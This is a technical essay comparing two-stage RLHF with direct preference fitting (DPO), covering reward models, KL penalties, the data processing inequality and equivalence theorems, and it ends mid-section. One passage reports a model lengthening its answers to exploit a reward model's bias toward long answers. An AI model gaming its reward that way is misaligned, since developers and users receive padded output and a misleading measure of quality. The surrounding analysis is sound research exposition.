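# Why learning a reward and then running reinforcement learning can beat fitting preferences directly

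## Two ways to fit a language model to human preferences

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model towards answers that people favour. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Human raters compare answers two at a time, and their choices are used to update the model's weights. Direct fitting does this in one step, by training the language model itself to make the recorded choices likely. The two-stage route, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate network, the reward model, to score answers in line with the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

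The two-stage route takes more computation and uses no additional human judgements, yet it often produces the better model. This is puzzling because, under idealised assumptions, both routes should produce the same model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two-stage route helps when judging an answer is easier to learn than producing one. The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) (Swamy et al., 2026) adds that the two-stage route needs less data in that case.

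### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions is called a policy, so researchers also call the language model a policy.

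A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one the rater preferred. For example, a prompt might ask for a summary of a long forum post by someone whose flatmate has not paid rent for three months. Answer A reads "Flatmate owes three months' rent. Should I tell the landlord?" Answer B reads "Having some problems with my flatmate lately and need advice." The rater picks A. The label does not record why A is better or by how much, and it does not cover any other summaries the model could have written.

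To get from choices to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, raters should choose A 50 per cent of the time; if A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, they should choose A about 82 per cent of the time. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Swamy and colleagues use this simplified model for most of their analysis, but concede that it is unreasonable when the data combine many raters' choices. Those combined choices can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) that no set of scores can reproduce.

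The reward model is a network that reads a prompt with a complete answer and outputs one score. Developers commonly start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The flatmate pair contributes a loss of 0.20 with the scores above, and would contribute 1.70 if the two scores were swapped. This is logistic regression, the standard method for sorting cases into two classes, applied to differences in score.

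### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the second stage the policy π writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training seeks the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that starting point. One draws answers from the policy, takes for each the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes it than the reference policy does, and averages. The result is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it grows large when the policy favours answers to which the reference policy gives almost no probability. The constant β sets the price of moving away. The penalty has a practical purpose, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain: it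 keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, often called the soft-optimal policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy makes summary B four times as likely as summary A. With β = 1, A's 1.5-point lead in reward multiplies its odds against B by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so A becomes slightly more likely than B. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 20, and A becomes about five times as likely as B.

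The formula alone does not give a usable model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Developers instead approximate the solution by sampling answers, scoring them, and raising the probability of those that score well. The standard algorithm for this has been proximal policy optimization (PPO).

### Direct fitting with DPO

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts by solving the formula above for the reward:

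r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ] )

This loss poses the same classification problem as the earlier one, on the same pairs, but with log-probability ratios in place of scores. In the flatmate example with β = 1, the odds of A against B rose by a factor of about 4.5, and the logarithm of that factor is 1.5, the original difference in reward. The policy is therefore also an implicit reward model, whose score for an answer is a sum over the answer's tokens. Swamy and colleagues call such a model "local" and a network that reads the whole answer before giving one score "global".

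Each DPO update pushes up the probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. But the loss constrains only the difference between the two ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found that the preferred answers in their data lost probability in this way, most clearly under direct fitting. The lost probability must go to other answers, which the preference pairs do not label.

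### Where the answers come from, and how to compare the results

Direct fitting is normally offline, meaning that the answers exist before training starts and don't change during it. RL is online, meaning that the policy being trained writes the answers, so the training data change as the policy does. The reward model, rather than people, labels these new answers.

The DPO loss works in either setting. In online DPO, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair. Swamy and colleagues sample 25 answers per prompt. Online DPO lets experimenters change the source of the answers and labels while keeping the loss the same.

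Some methods fall between offline and online training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, let a slightly outdated copy of the model write the answers and update that copy every few training steps, which they call semi-online training. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, prefer to classify methods by whether the model learns from its own current answers (on-policy) or from answers produced elsewhere (off-policy). This usually matches the division between online and offline, but a fixed dataset sampled from the starting model is offline and still nearly on-policy for the first few training steps.

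A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. Best-of-N samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For a given policy, the gain therefore depends on how well the reward model ranks that policy's answers, which makes best-of-N a convenient test of reward models.

Papers usually evaluate the finished policy by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, generally another language model, prefers its answer to a reference answer. Judges and reference answers differ between papers, so a win rate of 60 per cent in one is hard to compare with 55 per cent in another. Length can also distort win rates. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer as their model exploited the reward model's tendency to score long answers higher, and they reported win rates corrected for length.

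### The advantage to be explained

Rafailov and colleagues first reported that DPO matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. During 2024, the evidence began to favour PPO and online training. Tang and colleagues applied one loss, a close relative of DPO, offline and online on four preference datasets. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had the higher win rate, and their best results were better on all four datasets, although two of the differences were small. Only the offline runs benefited from a search over training settings. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a dialogue dataset, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42 per cent of cases and DPO's in 30, with 28 per cent ties. It also showed that PPO can perform poorly when badly configured.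 On introductory programming problems, PPO with a small batch size did much worse than the model it started from, but with a better configuration it did better than that model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2024) noted that earlier findings conflicted and concluded in favour of on-policy data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argued theoretically that offline methods need preference data covering more of the possible answers than online methods do. Three of its five authors later wrote *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which counts all four 2024 studies as evidence for the advantage of online methods.

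Later comparisons have had similar results. Lanchantin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on everyday user requests. Its length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4o as judge, was 32.0 per cent before training, 39.4 after offline DPO and 62.8 after online DPO. Updating the copy of the model that writes the answers only every tenth step still gave 61.1, so the answers apparently need to be recent but need not come from the latest version of the model. Developers now seldom use only one method. Zhao and colleagues describe recent systems that combine supervised training, preference optimisation and online RL in successive stages, often with automatic checkers as a source of reward. Their survey selects representative systems, so it does not measure how common this is.

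Not all of these results bear on the puzzle. On a set of competitive programming problems, Xu and colleagues report a pass rate of 22.4 per cent for PPO and zero for DPO, but the reward came from running each new program against test cases, which provided information that the DPO data did not contain. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments on user requests, the same ready-made reward model labelled the answers in both the offline and the online runs, so the comparison measures the value of fresh answers and does not test fitting human labels directly.

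The advantage of reinforcement learning is hardest to explain when both methods start from the same preference pairs and no other preference data is added later. Tang and colleagues tested this case. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters, both to label one set of pairs and to compare the final policies. The offline policy learned directly from those pairs, while the online policy learned from a smaller preference model trained on them. That preference model takes both answers as input together, so it differs slightly from the reward model described above. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in the version submitted to ICLR, also reports a gap on human-labelled summaries, with the same loss, starting model and preference data for both methods.

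Online learning is known to beat offline learning in RL generally, but Tang and colleagues point out that in ordinary RL the online learner receives the true reward for what it does, as a game-playing program receives the true score. When a language model is trained on human preferences, the online learner receives only a reward model's estimate, which is based on the same preference pairs that direct fitting uses.

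## What the data processing inequality does and does not rule out

The data processing inequality makes the advantage of the two-stage route look even stranger, but it does not determine which of the two routes should win. A reward model summarizes the preference pairs, so it cannot contain more information about the raters than the pairs do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* opens with this difficulty, noting that passing through a reward model can only lose information and that sampling from the policy cannot create any. Both claims rest on the inequality, which is a sound theorem.

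### Mutual information and the inequality

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when X and Y are independent. Suppose a rater is equally likely to favour either of two summaries, so her real preference X carries one bit of uncertainty. If the recorded label Y always matches her preference, I(X;Y) is one bit. If she clicks the wrong button one time in ten, I(X;Y) falls to about 0.53 bits.

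Now let a third variable Z depend on X only through Y, so that anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about Z from X. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

A clerk who copies the rater's labels and also makes a mistake one time in ten produces a copy that is wrong 18 per cent of the time and carries about 0.32 bits about her preference. A more accurate clerk could get closer to 0.53 bits, but nobody who works from the labels alone can exceed that. The label Y and the copy Z together reveal no more about her preference X than Y does, because Z depends on X only through Y, and Z alone cannot reveal more than Y and Z together.

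### The argument against the detour

Let W stand for the raters' preferences and D for the dataset of preference pairs. The two routes then form two chains:

- Direct fitting: W → D → policy
- Two-stage route: W → D → reward model → scored samples → policy

The case against the longer chain has five steps.

1. All information about the raters comes through D.
2. The reward model is a function of D and of a base model that both routes share.
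3. Sampling answers and scoring them with that reward model adds no human judgement.
4. So the two-stage policy carries no more information about the raters than D does.
5. So it cannot beat direct fitting.

Experimenters can make the first three steps true by design, and in the most careful comparisons they do. The first step fails if the reward comes from test cases or a ready-made reward model, as in two of the comparisons described earlier. The second step has to mention the base model because pre-training text is full of human opinion about good and bad writing, so a base model already has some information about what raters like before it is trained on any preference pairs. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR notes that whatever the reward model contains came from the preference data or the shared base model, and that direct fitting has access to both. The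 March 2025 text lacks that sentence. Strictly, step 4 concerns what each policy learns about the raters beyond what the base model held at the start. The random numbers used in sampling make no difference because they are independent of the raters.

With that adjustment, step 4 applies the inequality correctly, but step 5 does not. The directly fitted policy is also a function of D and the base model, so the inequality gives it the same upper bound. A shared upper bound does not determine which of the two quantities is larger.

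The second fault in step 5 is that mutual information does not measure how good a policy is. Suppose a policy ranks the answers to every prompt by probability in exactly the reverse of the raters' order. It carries as much information about their preferences as a policy that ranks the answers in the raters' order, since reversing either ranking gives the other. But the answer it gives most often is the one raters like least.

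Step 5 would follow if direct fitting made the best possible use of the dataset. An ideal learner holding D could run the two-stage route itself and adopt the result whenever it was better, so the two-stage route could not beat it. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the corresponding result for sorting cases into two classes. A classifier that uses the true probabilities has the lowest possible error rate, so processing its input first never improves it. But DPO is one procedure with one loss, and nobody has shown that it is ideal in this sense. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* does not claim that it is, and uses the inequality to show why the two-stage route's advantage needs explaining.

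### Ten readings from a straight line

Fitting a curve to noisy measurements shows how a procedure that discards data can do better than one that keeps it all. Suppose someone measures the height of a straight line at ten points, each with an independent error of variance σ². A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, enough to pass through all ten readings. It preserves the data exactly, since anyone with the coefficients can recompute the readings. A straight line fitted by least squares keeps only two numbers, a slope and an intercept, and nobody can recover the readings from them.

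The polynomial passes through every reading, so its error at each measured point is the measurement error, and its expected squared error against the true line is σ². The measurement errors can move the ten readings in ten independent directions, but the fitted line can follow them in only two, by shifting or tilting, so its expected squared error at the measured points is 0.2σ². The difference is much larger between the points. If the measurements are evenly spaced, the polynomial's expected squared error halfway between the first and second is about 38σ², while the line's is about 0.3σ².

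If the errors follow a normal distribution of known variance, the comparison counts even more against step 5. The fitted slope and intercept then contain all the information the ten readings carry about the true line, and so do the polynomial's ten coefficients. Both fits therefore have the same mutual information with the true line, but the polynomial has five times the squared error. Someone who had only the polynomial could still remove the extra error by fitting a line to its values at the ten measured points.

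The line has the lower error because the true relationship is straight. If it were curved, the line's error would also include the mean squared distance between the true curve and the straight line nearest to it, and once that term exceeded 0.8σ², the polynomial would have the lower error at the measured points. So discarding data helps when most of what is discarded is noise, and choosing a straight line means assuming which part is noise. That assumption does not come from the readings, so the inequality, which covers only the information in the readings, does not account for it.

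Turgeman and Tirer found the same effect in classification. Their data are two classes of points in a high-dimensional space, each scattered evenly around its own centre. Their classifier estimates the two centres from labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. With unlimited examples, it becomes the ideal classifier. They prove that first projecting the points onto fewer dimensions lowers the error for any finite number of examples, equal for both classes, provided the projection keeps the direction that separates the centres. The proof uses an approximation that is accurate when both numbers of dimensions are large. For 1,000 dimensions, ten labelled examples per class and centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error rate of about 30 per cent, which falls to about 10 per cent after projection to 100 dimensions. The ideal classifier's error rate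 is 2.3 per cent in both cases.

In their construction, though, one learns the right projection from a large supply of unlabelled points, which is more data than the classifier had. Supporters of the two-stage route cannot point to a similar supply of extra human judgements. If the reward model does for preference pairs what the projection does here, the knowledge of what to discard must come from the shared base model or from the way networks learn.

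### Learners with limited computation

Mutual information also assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted encrypted messages. Such an observer could decrypt the messages if they knew the public key, so the encrypted and plain text have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans. But a reader who cannot break the cipher can't use the encrypted text to learn those plans.

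Their remedy is to fix in advance a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear functions or all networks of a certain design. Write H_V(W | D) for the lowest average log loss that any member of V achieves when it predicts W from D, and H_V(W) for the lowest it achieves without seeing D. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(D → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | D)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families the data processing inequality no longer holds. Deciphering a message adds no facts, but it raises the message's usable information from almost nothing to a good deal. Another example is a pair of random bits with a target that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. A predictor that can only weigh the bits separately does no better than chance, so the usable information is zero. Adding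 the product of the two bits as a third input raises it to one full bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a network's internal representation can contain a great deal of information about a target in a form that a linear predictor cannot use.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and separate what a bounded learner can learn from what will always look random to it. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the average length of the data encoded with it. The chosen program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a learner can extract within T. The average length of the encoded data is the data's time-bounded entropy.

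Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both grow when data is processed. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random seed into a long string by fixed rules. To an observer with unlimited computation, the string contains no more information than the seed. To any observer limited to polynomial time, it looks almost entirely random, so its time-bounded entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity stays near zero. Processing can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. The model learned one rule's pattern almost at once and never learned to predict another's output. On a third rule, hardly different as a program, the model kept improving with further training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. Some computations, but not all, can thus produce something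 for a bounded learner to learn.

This weakens the argument against the detour at step 4. The two-stage policy still has no more mutual information with the raters than the dataset does, but it might contain more usable information about them. Finzi and colleagues advise anyone who generates synthetic data to favour transformations that are hard to invert, because these can create information for a bounded learner. In a related way, RL spends its computation on the harder direction, from a reward to its soft-optimal policy. Computing that policy requires a sum over every possible answer, whereas the DPO formula recovers the reward from the policy, up to a constant for each prompt, by taking one logarithm.

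That does not explain why RL on a learned reward can beat direct fitting. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. Their favourite example, the game-playing program AlphaZero, also makes RL on human preferences look better than it is. AlphaZero started from the rules of the game, without any human games, and the rules are never wrong about who has won. A reward model makes mistakes, and computation spent on it brings out the consequences of those mistakes along with those of the raters' preferences. Direct fitting also uses computation to turn preference pairs into a policy, so one would still need to know why its computation leaves the information in a less usable form.

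### Whether a policy's own answers have value in themselves

A common explanation for the puzzle is that reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own answers. Tang and colleagues concluded that on-policy sampling plays a "pivotal role", and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because pairs drawn from the current policy are better at exposing mistakes in its ranking of answers, which fixed comparisons can miss. For example, a policy might have come to favour a vague type of summary that appears nowhere in the original pairs. Sampling from the policy produces these summaries, and the reward model's low scores then correct the policy.

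The informational objection, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* puts it, is that the correction was available all along in a reward model trained on the old pairs. Writing text does not put questions to any outside world either, as moving a robot's arm would. The paper adds that, given the reward model, one could in principle find the optimal policy without sampling a single answer, by a form of dynamic programming called soft value iteration. It starts from complete answers, whose value is their reward, and works backwards one token at a time:

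V(text so far) = log Σ exp( V(text so far + next token) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The optimal policy chooses each token with probability exp( V(text so far + next token) − V(text so far) ). This is the version that rewards entropy, without a reference policy. If a partial summary has just two possible last tokens, and the finished answers score 2.0 and 0.5, its value is 2.20 and the policy picks the better ending 82 per cent of the time. Nothing in the procedure involves chance.

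The reply is right that samples reveal only what was already implicit in the reward model, but it shows much less about what works in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ different answers of 50 tokens, and the calculation has to visit all of them, because a reward model that reads whole answers offers no general way to score several at once. A learner with ordinary computing resources finds the few answers that matter by sampling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* allows that redundant samples may help in a similar way. It compares them to extra numbers in a Sudoku grid, which make the puzzle quicker to solve even when the first ones already fixed the answer, but the paper's own test with extra prompts gave this idea little support.

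Tang and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the samples' content from the effect of the order in which the learner sees them. They saved every labeled pair from an online run, in batches of 32. Training offline on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline. Shuffling preserves all the information the pairs contain about the raters, but on three of the four datasets most of the online advantage disappeared, and the result was little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, a collection of chatbot comparisons called Chat Arena, the shuffled data came much closer to the online result. Performance dropped only when the order was heavily disturbed.

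Training on better answers did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the finished online policies, which wrote good answers, and had the large model that stood in for human raters label them. Offline training on these pairs therefore used new labels from that model, which the online run never had, yet the policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Offline training did better when the answers came from a policy close to the one it started from, as they do in the first steps of an online run.

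These results are hard to reconcile with any account in which a policy's quality depends on how much information its training data contains. They favour an account in which an answer is useful if the policy is currently likely to write it. This is compatible with the informational objection, because Tang and colleagues do not claim that the samples contain new facts about raters. But their finding concerns when to show a learner a label, and it assumes a preference model whose labels on new answers are worth learning from.

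The fitted line discards noise because it has two parameters where the polynomial has ten. That comparison is least helpful here, because in the controlled experiments of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* the reward model is as large as the policy, so its size doesn't force it to drop the noise in the preference pairs and keep the signal. The inequality allows a lossy step to help or harm, but it doesn't explain why this one helps so often.

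## When the two routes end at the same policy

The data processing inequality puts the same upper bound on both routes. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that both have the same best policies, provided that reward models and policies can express the same functions and that every training stage finds its true optimum. In experiments the two routes end at different policies, both because an assumption fails and because the theorem leaves something open.

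### A policy used as a reward model

Without the reference policy, DPO's implicit reward for an answer is simply log π(y | x), the sum of its token log-probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy used as a reward model in this way predicts that raters choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

σ( log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x) ) = π(y₁ | x) / ( π(y₁ | x) + π(y₂ | x) )

A policy that makes summary A three times as likely as summary B therefore predicts that raters choose A three times out of four.

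Suppose Π is the set of policies that a given network can represent, R is the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent, and R(Π) is the set of reward functions given by the summed log-probabilities of each policy in Π. The central assumption of the theorems is that R = R(Π). The two sets only need to match up to a constant for each prompt, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry predictions nor the soft-optimal policy. Exact equality would rule out most reward models, since the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one and a reward model's scores have no such constraint.

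### Projections in two directions

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, because KL(p ‖ q) averages over answers drawn from p. When p is the data and q the model, it is called the forward KL. It is large if the model gives little probability to answers that are common in the data, and minimising it is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the data. The reverse KL averages over answers drawn from the model instead, and it is large if the model often produces answers that have almost no probability under the target distribution. Projecting onto a set means finding the member of that set with the smallest divergence.

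Reward-model training is a forward projection of the recorded choices onto R, and direct fitting is a forward projection of the same choices onto Π. Lemma 2.1 of the paper shows that the RL stage is a reverse projection. Let P_r be the soft-optimal distribution for a reward r, which gives each answer the probability exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x). Then for any policy π

KL(π ‖ P_r) = log Z(x) − ( average reward of π + entropy of π )

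Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, the policy closest to P_r also maximises the sum of reward and entropy, which is the objective in this form of RL. The lemma holds even if no policy in Π matches P_r exactly. The same argument works with a KL penalty in place of the entropy term, but the target becomes P_r multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled to sum to one.

### The equivalence without a reference policy

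Theorem 2.2 states that if R = R(Π), the two-stage route and direct fitting have the same optimal policies. The proof has three steps:

1. Both routes maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so they find the same best functions. Every best reward function is therefore the log-probability of some best directly fitted policy, π̂.
2. The soft-optimal distribution for that reward is proportional to exp(log π̂(y | x)), which is π̂ itself.
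3. By Lemma 2.1, RL returns the policy in Π closest to this distribution. Since π̂ belongs to Π and its distance is zero, RL returns π̂.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Raters compare A with B four times and choose A three times, and they compare B with C three times and choose B twice. The likelihood is highest when the predicted probabilities equal these shares, so σ(r_A − r_B) = 3/4 and σ(r_B − r_C) = 2/3. The reward gaps are therefore ln 3 and ln 2. Setting C's reward to zero gives B a reward of ln 2 and A a reward of ln 6. The exponentials of the rewards for A, B and C are 6, 2 and 1, so the soft-optimal policy gives the answers probabilities of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

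Direct fitting needs a policy that makes A three times as likely as B, and B twice as likely as C. The only such policy again gives A, B and C probabilities of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Both routes also predict that A would beat C six times out of seven, although nobody compared them.

The theorem holds even if raters' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. If their choices formed an evenly balanced cycle among three answers, both routes would give each answer a probability of one third, a policy that misrepresents the raters' preferences.

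### Adding the reference policy

Theorem 2.3 extends the result to the DPO loss and to RL with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with β = 1. The fitted rewards stay the same. RL multiplies the reference probabilities by 6, 2 and 1, which gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 2.3, gives about 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22. DPO must triple the odds of A against B, from 2/3 to 2, and double the odds of B against C, from 0.6 to 1.2, which gives the same policy.

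This version needs an extra assumption, because DPO fits log π − log π_ref rather than log π. Even if R = R(Π), subtracting log π_ref can produce functions outside R, and then the two routes search different sets. The theorem therefore assumes realizability, meaning that the policies that maximise the likelihood among all possible policies, with and without the reference policy, belong to Π. The DPO optimum is then the reference-free optimum multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled to sum to one. In the example, the products sum to about 0.26 before rescaling. Both texts of the paper leave out the rescaling, but this is harmless because the missing constant is the same for every answer to a prompt.

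*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) disputes the equivalence. Its Theorem 3.5 claims that the two objectives agree if and only if every recorded pair satisfies

log( π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) > −( r*(y⁺) − r*(y⁻) ) / β

where r* is the true reward. In other words, the policy that is optimal for the true reward must make every preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. When the condition fails, the paper argues, RLHF aims at a definite difference in log-probability while DPO only pushes the preferred answer up relative to the reference policy.

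The three answers provide a counterexample when their reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the fitted rewards are the true ones. The condition then fails for B over C, because C starts 3.5 times as likely as B and the reward favours B only by a factor of two. RL and DPO still both arrive at about 0.35, 0.24 and 0.41. The failed condition does show that both routes can leave C more likely than B even though raters usually prefer B.

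When each pair of answers has only one label, DPO pushes the rejected answer's probability towards zero without limit. The preferred answer has won every recorded comparison, and no finite difference in reward predicts that with certainty, so a larger difference always raises the likelihood. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that some public datasets have two answers and one label per prompt, and that the minimisers of the DPO loss then ignore the reference policy whatever the value of β. A reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem. Its score differences also grow without limit, so no fixed β can keep the soft-optimal policy close to the reference policy. Real training runs stop long before this limit. Hu and colleagues add that early stopping and weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, can obscure the link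 between DPO and RLHF, because the derivation of DPO assumes optimisation without constraints.

### The two-stage route as imitation

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar pair of projections, and the version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR cites it as concurrent work. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues start from a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r) and choose r by minimising the forward KL, so that the policy imitates the answers raters chose. This requires a sum over every possible answer. Replacing it with a sum over the two answers in each pair gives exactly the usual reward-model loss. The RL stage then distils the result into an ordinary policy by minimising the reverse KL.

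In the seven comparisons above, raters chose A three times, B three times and C once, so a policy that imitated the chosen answers would give them probabilities of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Reward learning also accounts for which answer each winner beat, and gives 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. RLHF is therefore only approximately a form of imitation.

Xiao and colleagues also ask why RLHF does better than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. They argue that the two should share an optimum only with full data coverage and unlimited computation. Otherwise, the forward KL used in supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over everything in the data, while the reverse KL used in RLHF concentrates it on high-reward answers. This doesn't explain RLHF's advantage over DPO, because DPO also learns from the rejected answers.

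The March 2025 text of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* includes another equivalence, for learning from expert examples, that was dropped from the ICLR submission. SPIN treats the expert's answer as preferred and the policy's own answer as rejected. With a linear loss, its average update equals that of supervised fine-tuning, because the policy's own answers contribute zero on average. This result does not assume matching classes.

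### An answer that nobody compared

Now suppose the prompt has a fourth possible answer, D, which appears in no comparison. The likelihood does not depend on D's reward, so the reward model can assign D any reward without fitting the data worse. Without a reference policy, a reward of zero for D leads to a policy that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. A reward of ln 27 changes these to about 0.17, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.75.

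Direct fitting also leaves D's probability open, since any policy that keeps A, B and C in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1 is optimal. Each such policy with a non-zero probability for D corresponds to one reward for D, so the two routes still have the same set of optima. This is why the ICLR submission states its theorems for full sets of optima. The March text refers to a single optimum, which its proofs assume "for simplicity", and notes that the argument extends to sets.

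Two training runs can end at different policies even when the two methods have the same set of optima. In reward-model training, D's score depends on how the network generalises from the text of A, B and C. If D differs from A by one typing error, it will probably score about as well as A. In direct fitting, D's probability changes because training on A, B and C alters weights that also affect D's tokens. The theorem does not guarantee that these two processes agree, so one run could give D a probability of 0.10 and the other 0.75, and both would be optimal.

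In the RL stage, the KL penalty lets D's probability move away from its reference value only as far as the rewards justify. The DPO loss has no term for D, so it can't keep D's probability near that value. *The Importance of Online Data* argues that offline methods need broader preference data because of this weakness.

In a real dataset, almost every possible answer is like D. The summarisation data in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* contain about 93,000 training pairs, which cover a negligible fraction of the summaries a model could write. More labels on the same pairs would make the fitted rewards for those answers more precise but would not constrain the rewards for any others. So the two routes can produce policies of very different quality even though, as the paper correctly claims, they share the same optima whatever answers the data cover. With finite data, the network's design, its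 starting weights and the optimiser determine which optimum a run approaches. The paper's explanation for the gap in quality, that reward learning tends to find simple functions, is a claim about which optimum that will be.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

The theorems assume matching classes and exact optimisation, and Theorem 2.3 also assumes realizability. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a real language model.

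In the controlled experiments, the reward model and the policy share the same backbone and differ only in the last layer, so their classes are similar, but nobody has proved that they are the same. The policy network computes each term of the implicit reward from the preceding text alone, and its next-token probabilities at every position must sum to one. The explicit reward model has neither restriction. In RL terms, the policy's outputs act as soft Q-functions, which measure how much reward a partial answer can still lead to. A score may need a larger network in one form than in the other. Some developers also choose very different sizes for the two models. One RLHF system from 2022 paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of six billion.

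Optimisation is never exact in practice, but the ICLR submission argues that it is equally imperfect in the offline and online runs, and so is unlikely to explain the gap between them. This is a fair point about the policy updates, which use the same loss and settings in both, but it is less convincing for the two likelihood fits that the theorem compares. According to the paper's training details, the reward model uses ten times DPO's learning rate and half its batch size, so it gets twice as many updates from one pass over the same pairs. The paper reports that a low learning rate worked much better for DPO, which is a good reason to use different rates, but the two fits may still stop at different distances from their optima.

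Realizability is the least plausible assumption. The ICLR submission requires Π to contain every policy that maximises the likelihood, including those that differ only on answers nobody compared. This requirement is modest with four possible answers, but no finite network can meet it with 10²³⁵. The March text requires only that Π contain two particular optima, which is easier to satisfy, but this weaker condition relies on the assumption that the data determine a single optimum.

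### What happens when the classes differ

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumptions of matching classes and realizability but keeps unlimited data and exact optimisation. It finds that either route can produce the better policy, depending on which class is too small.

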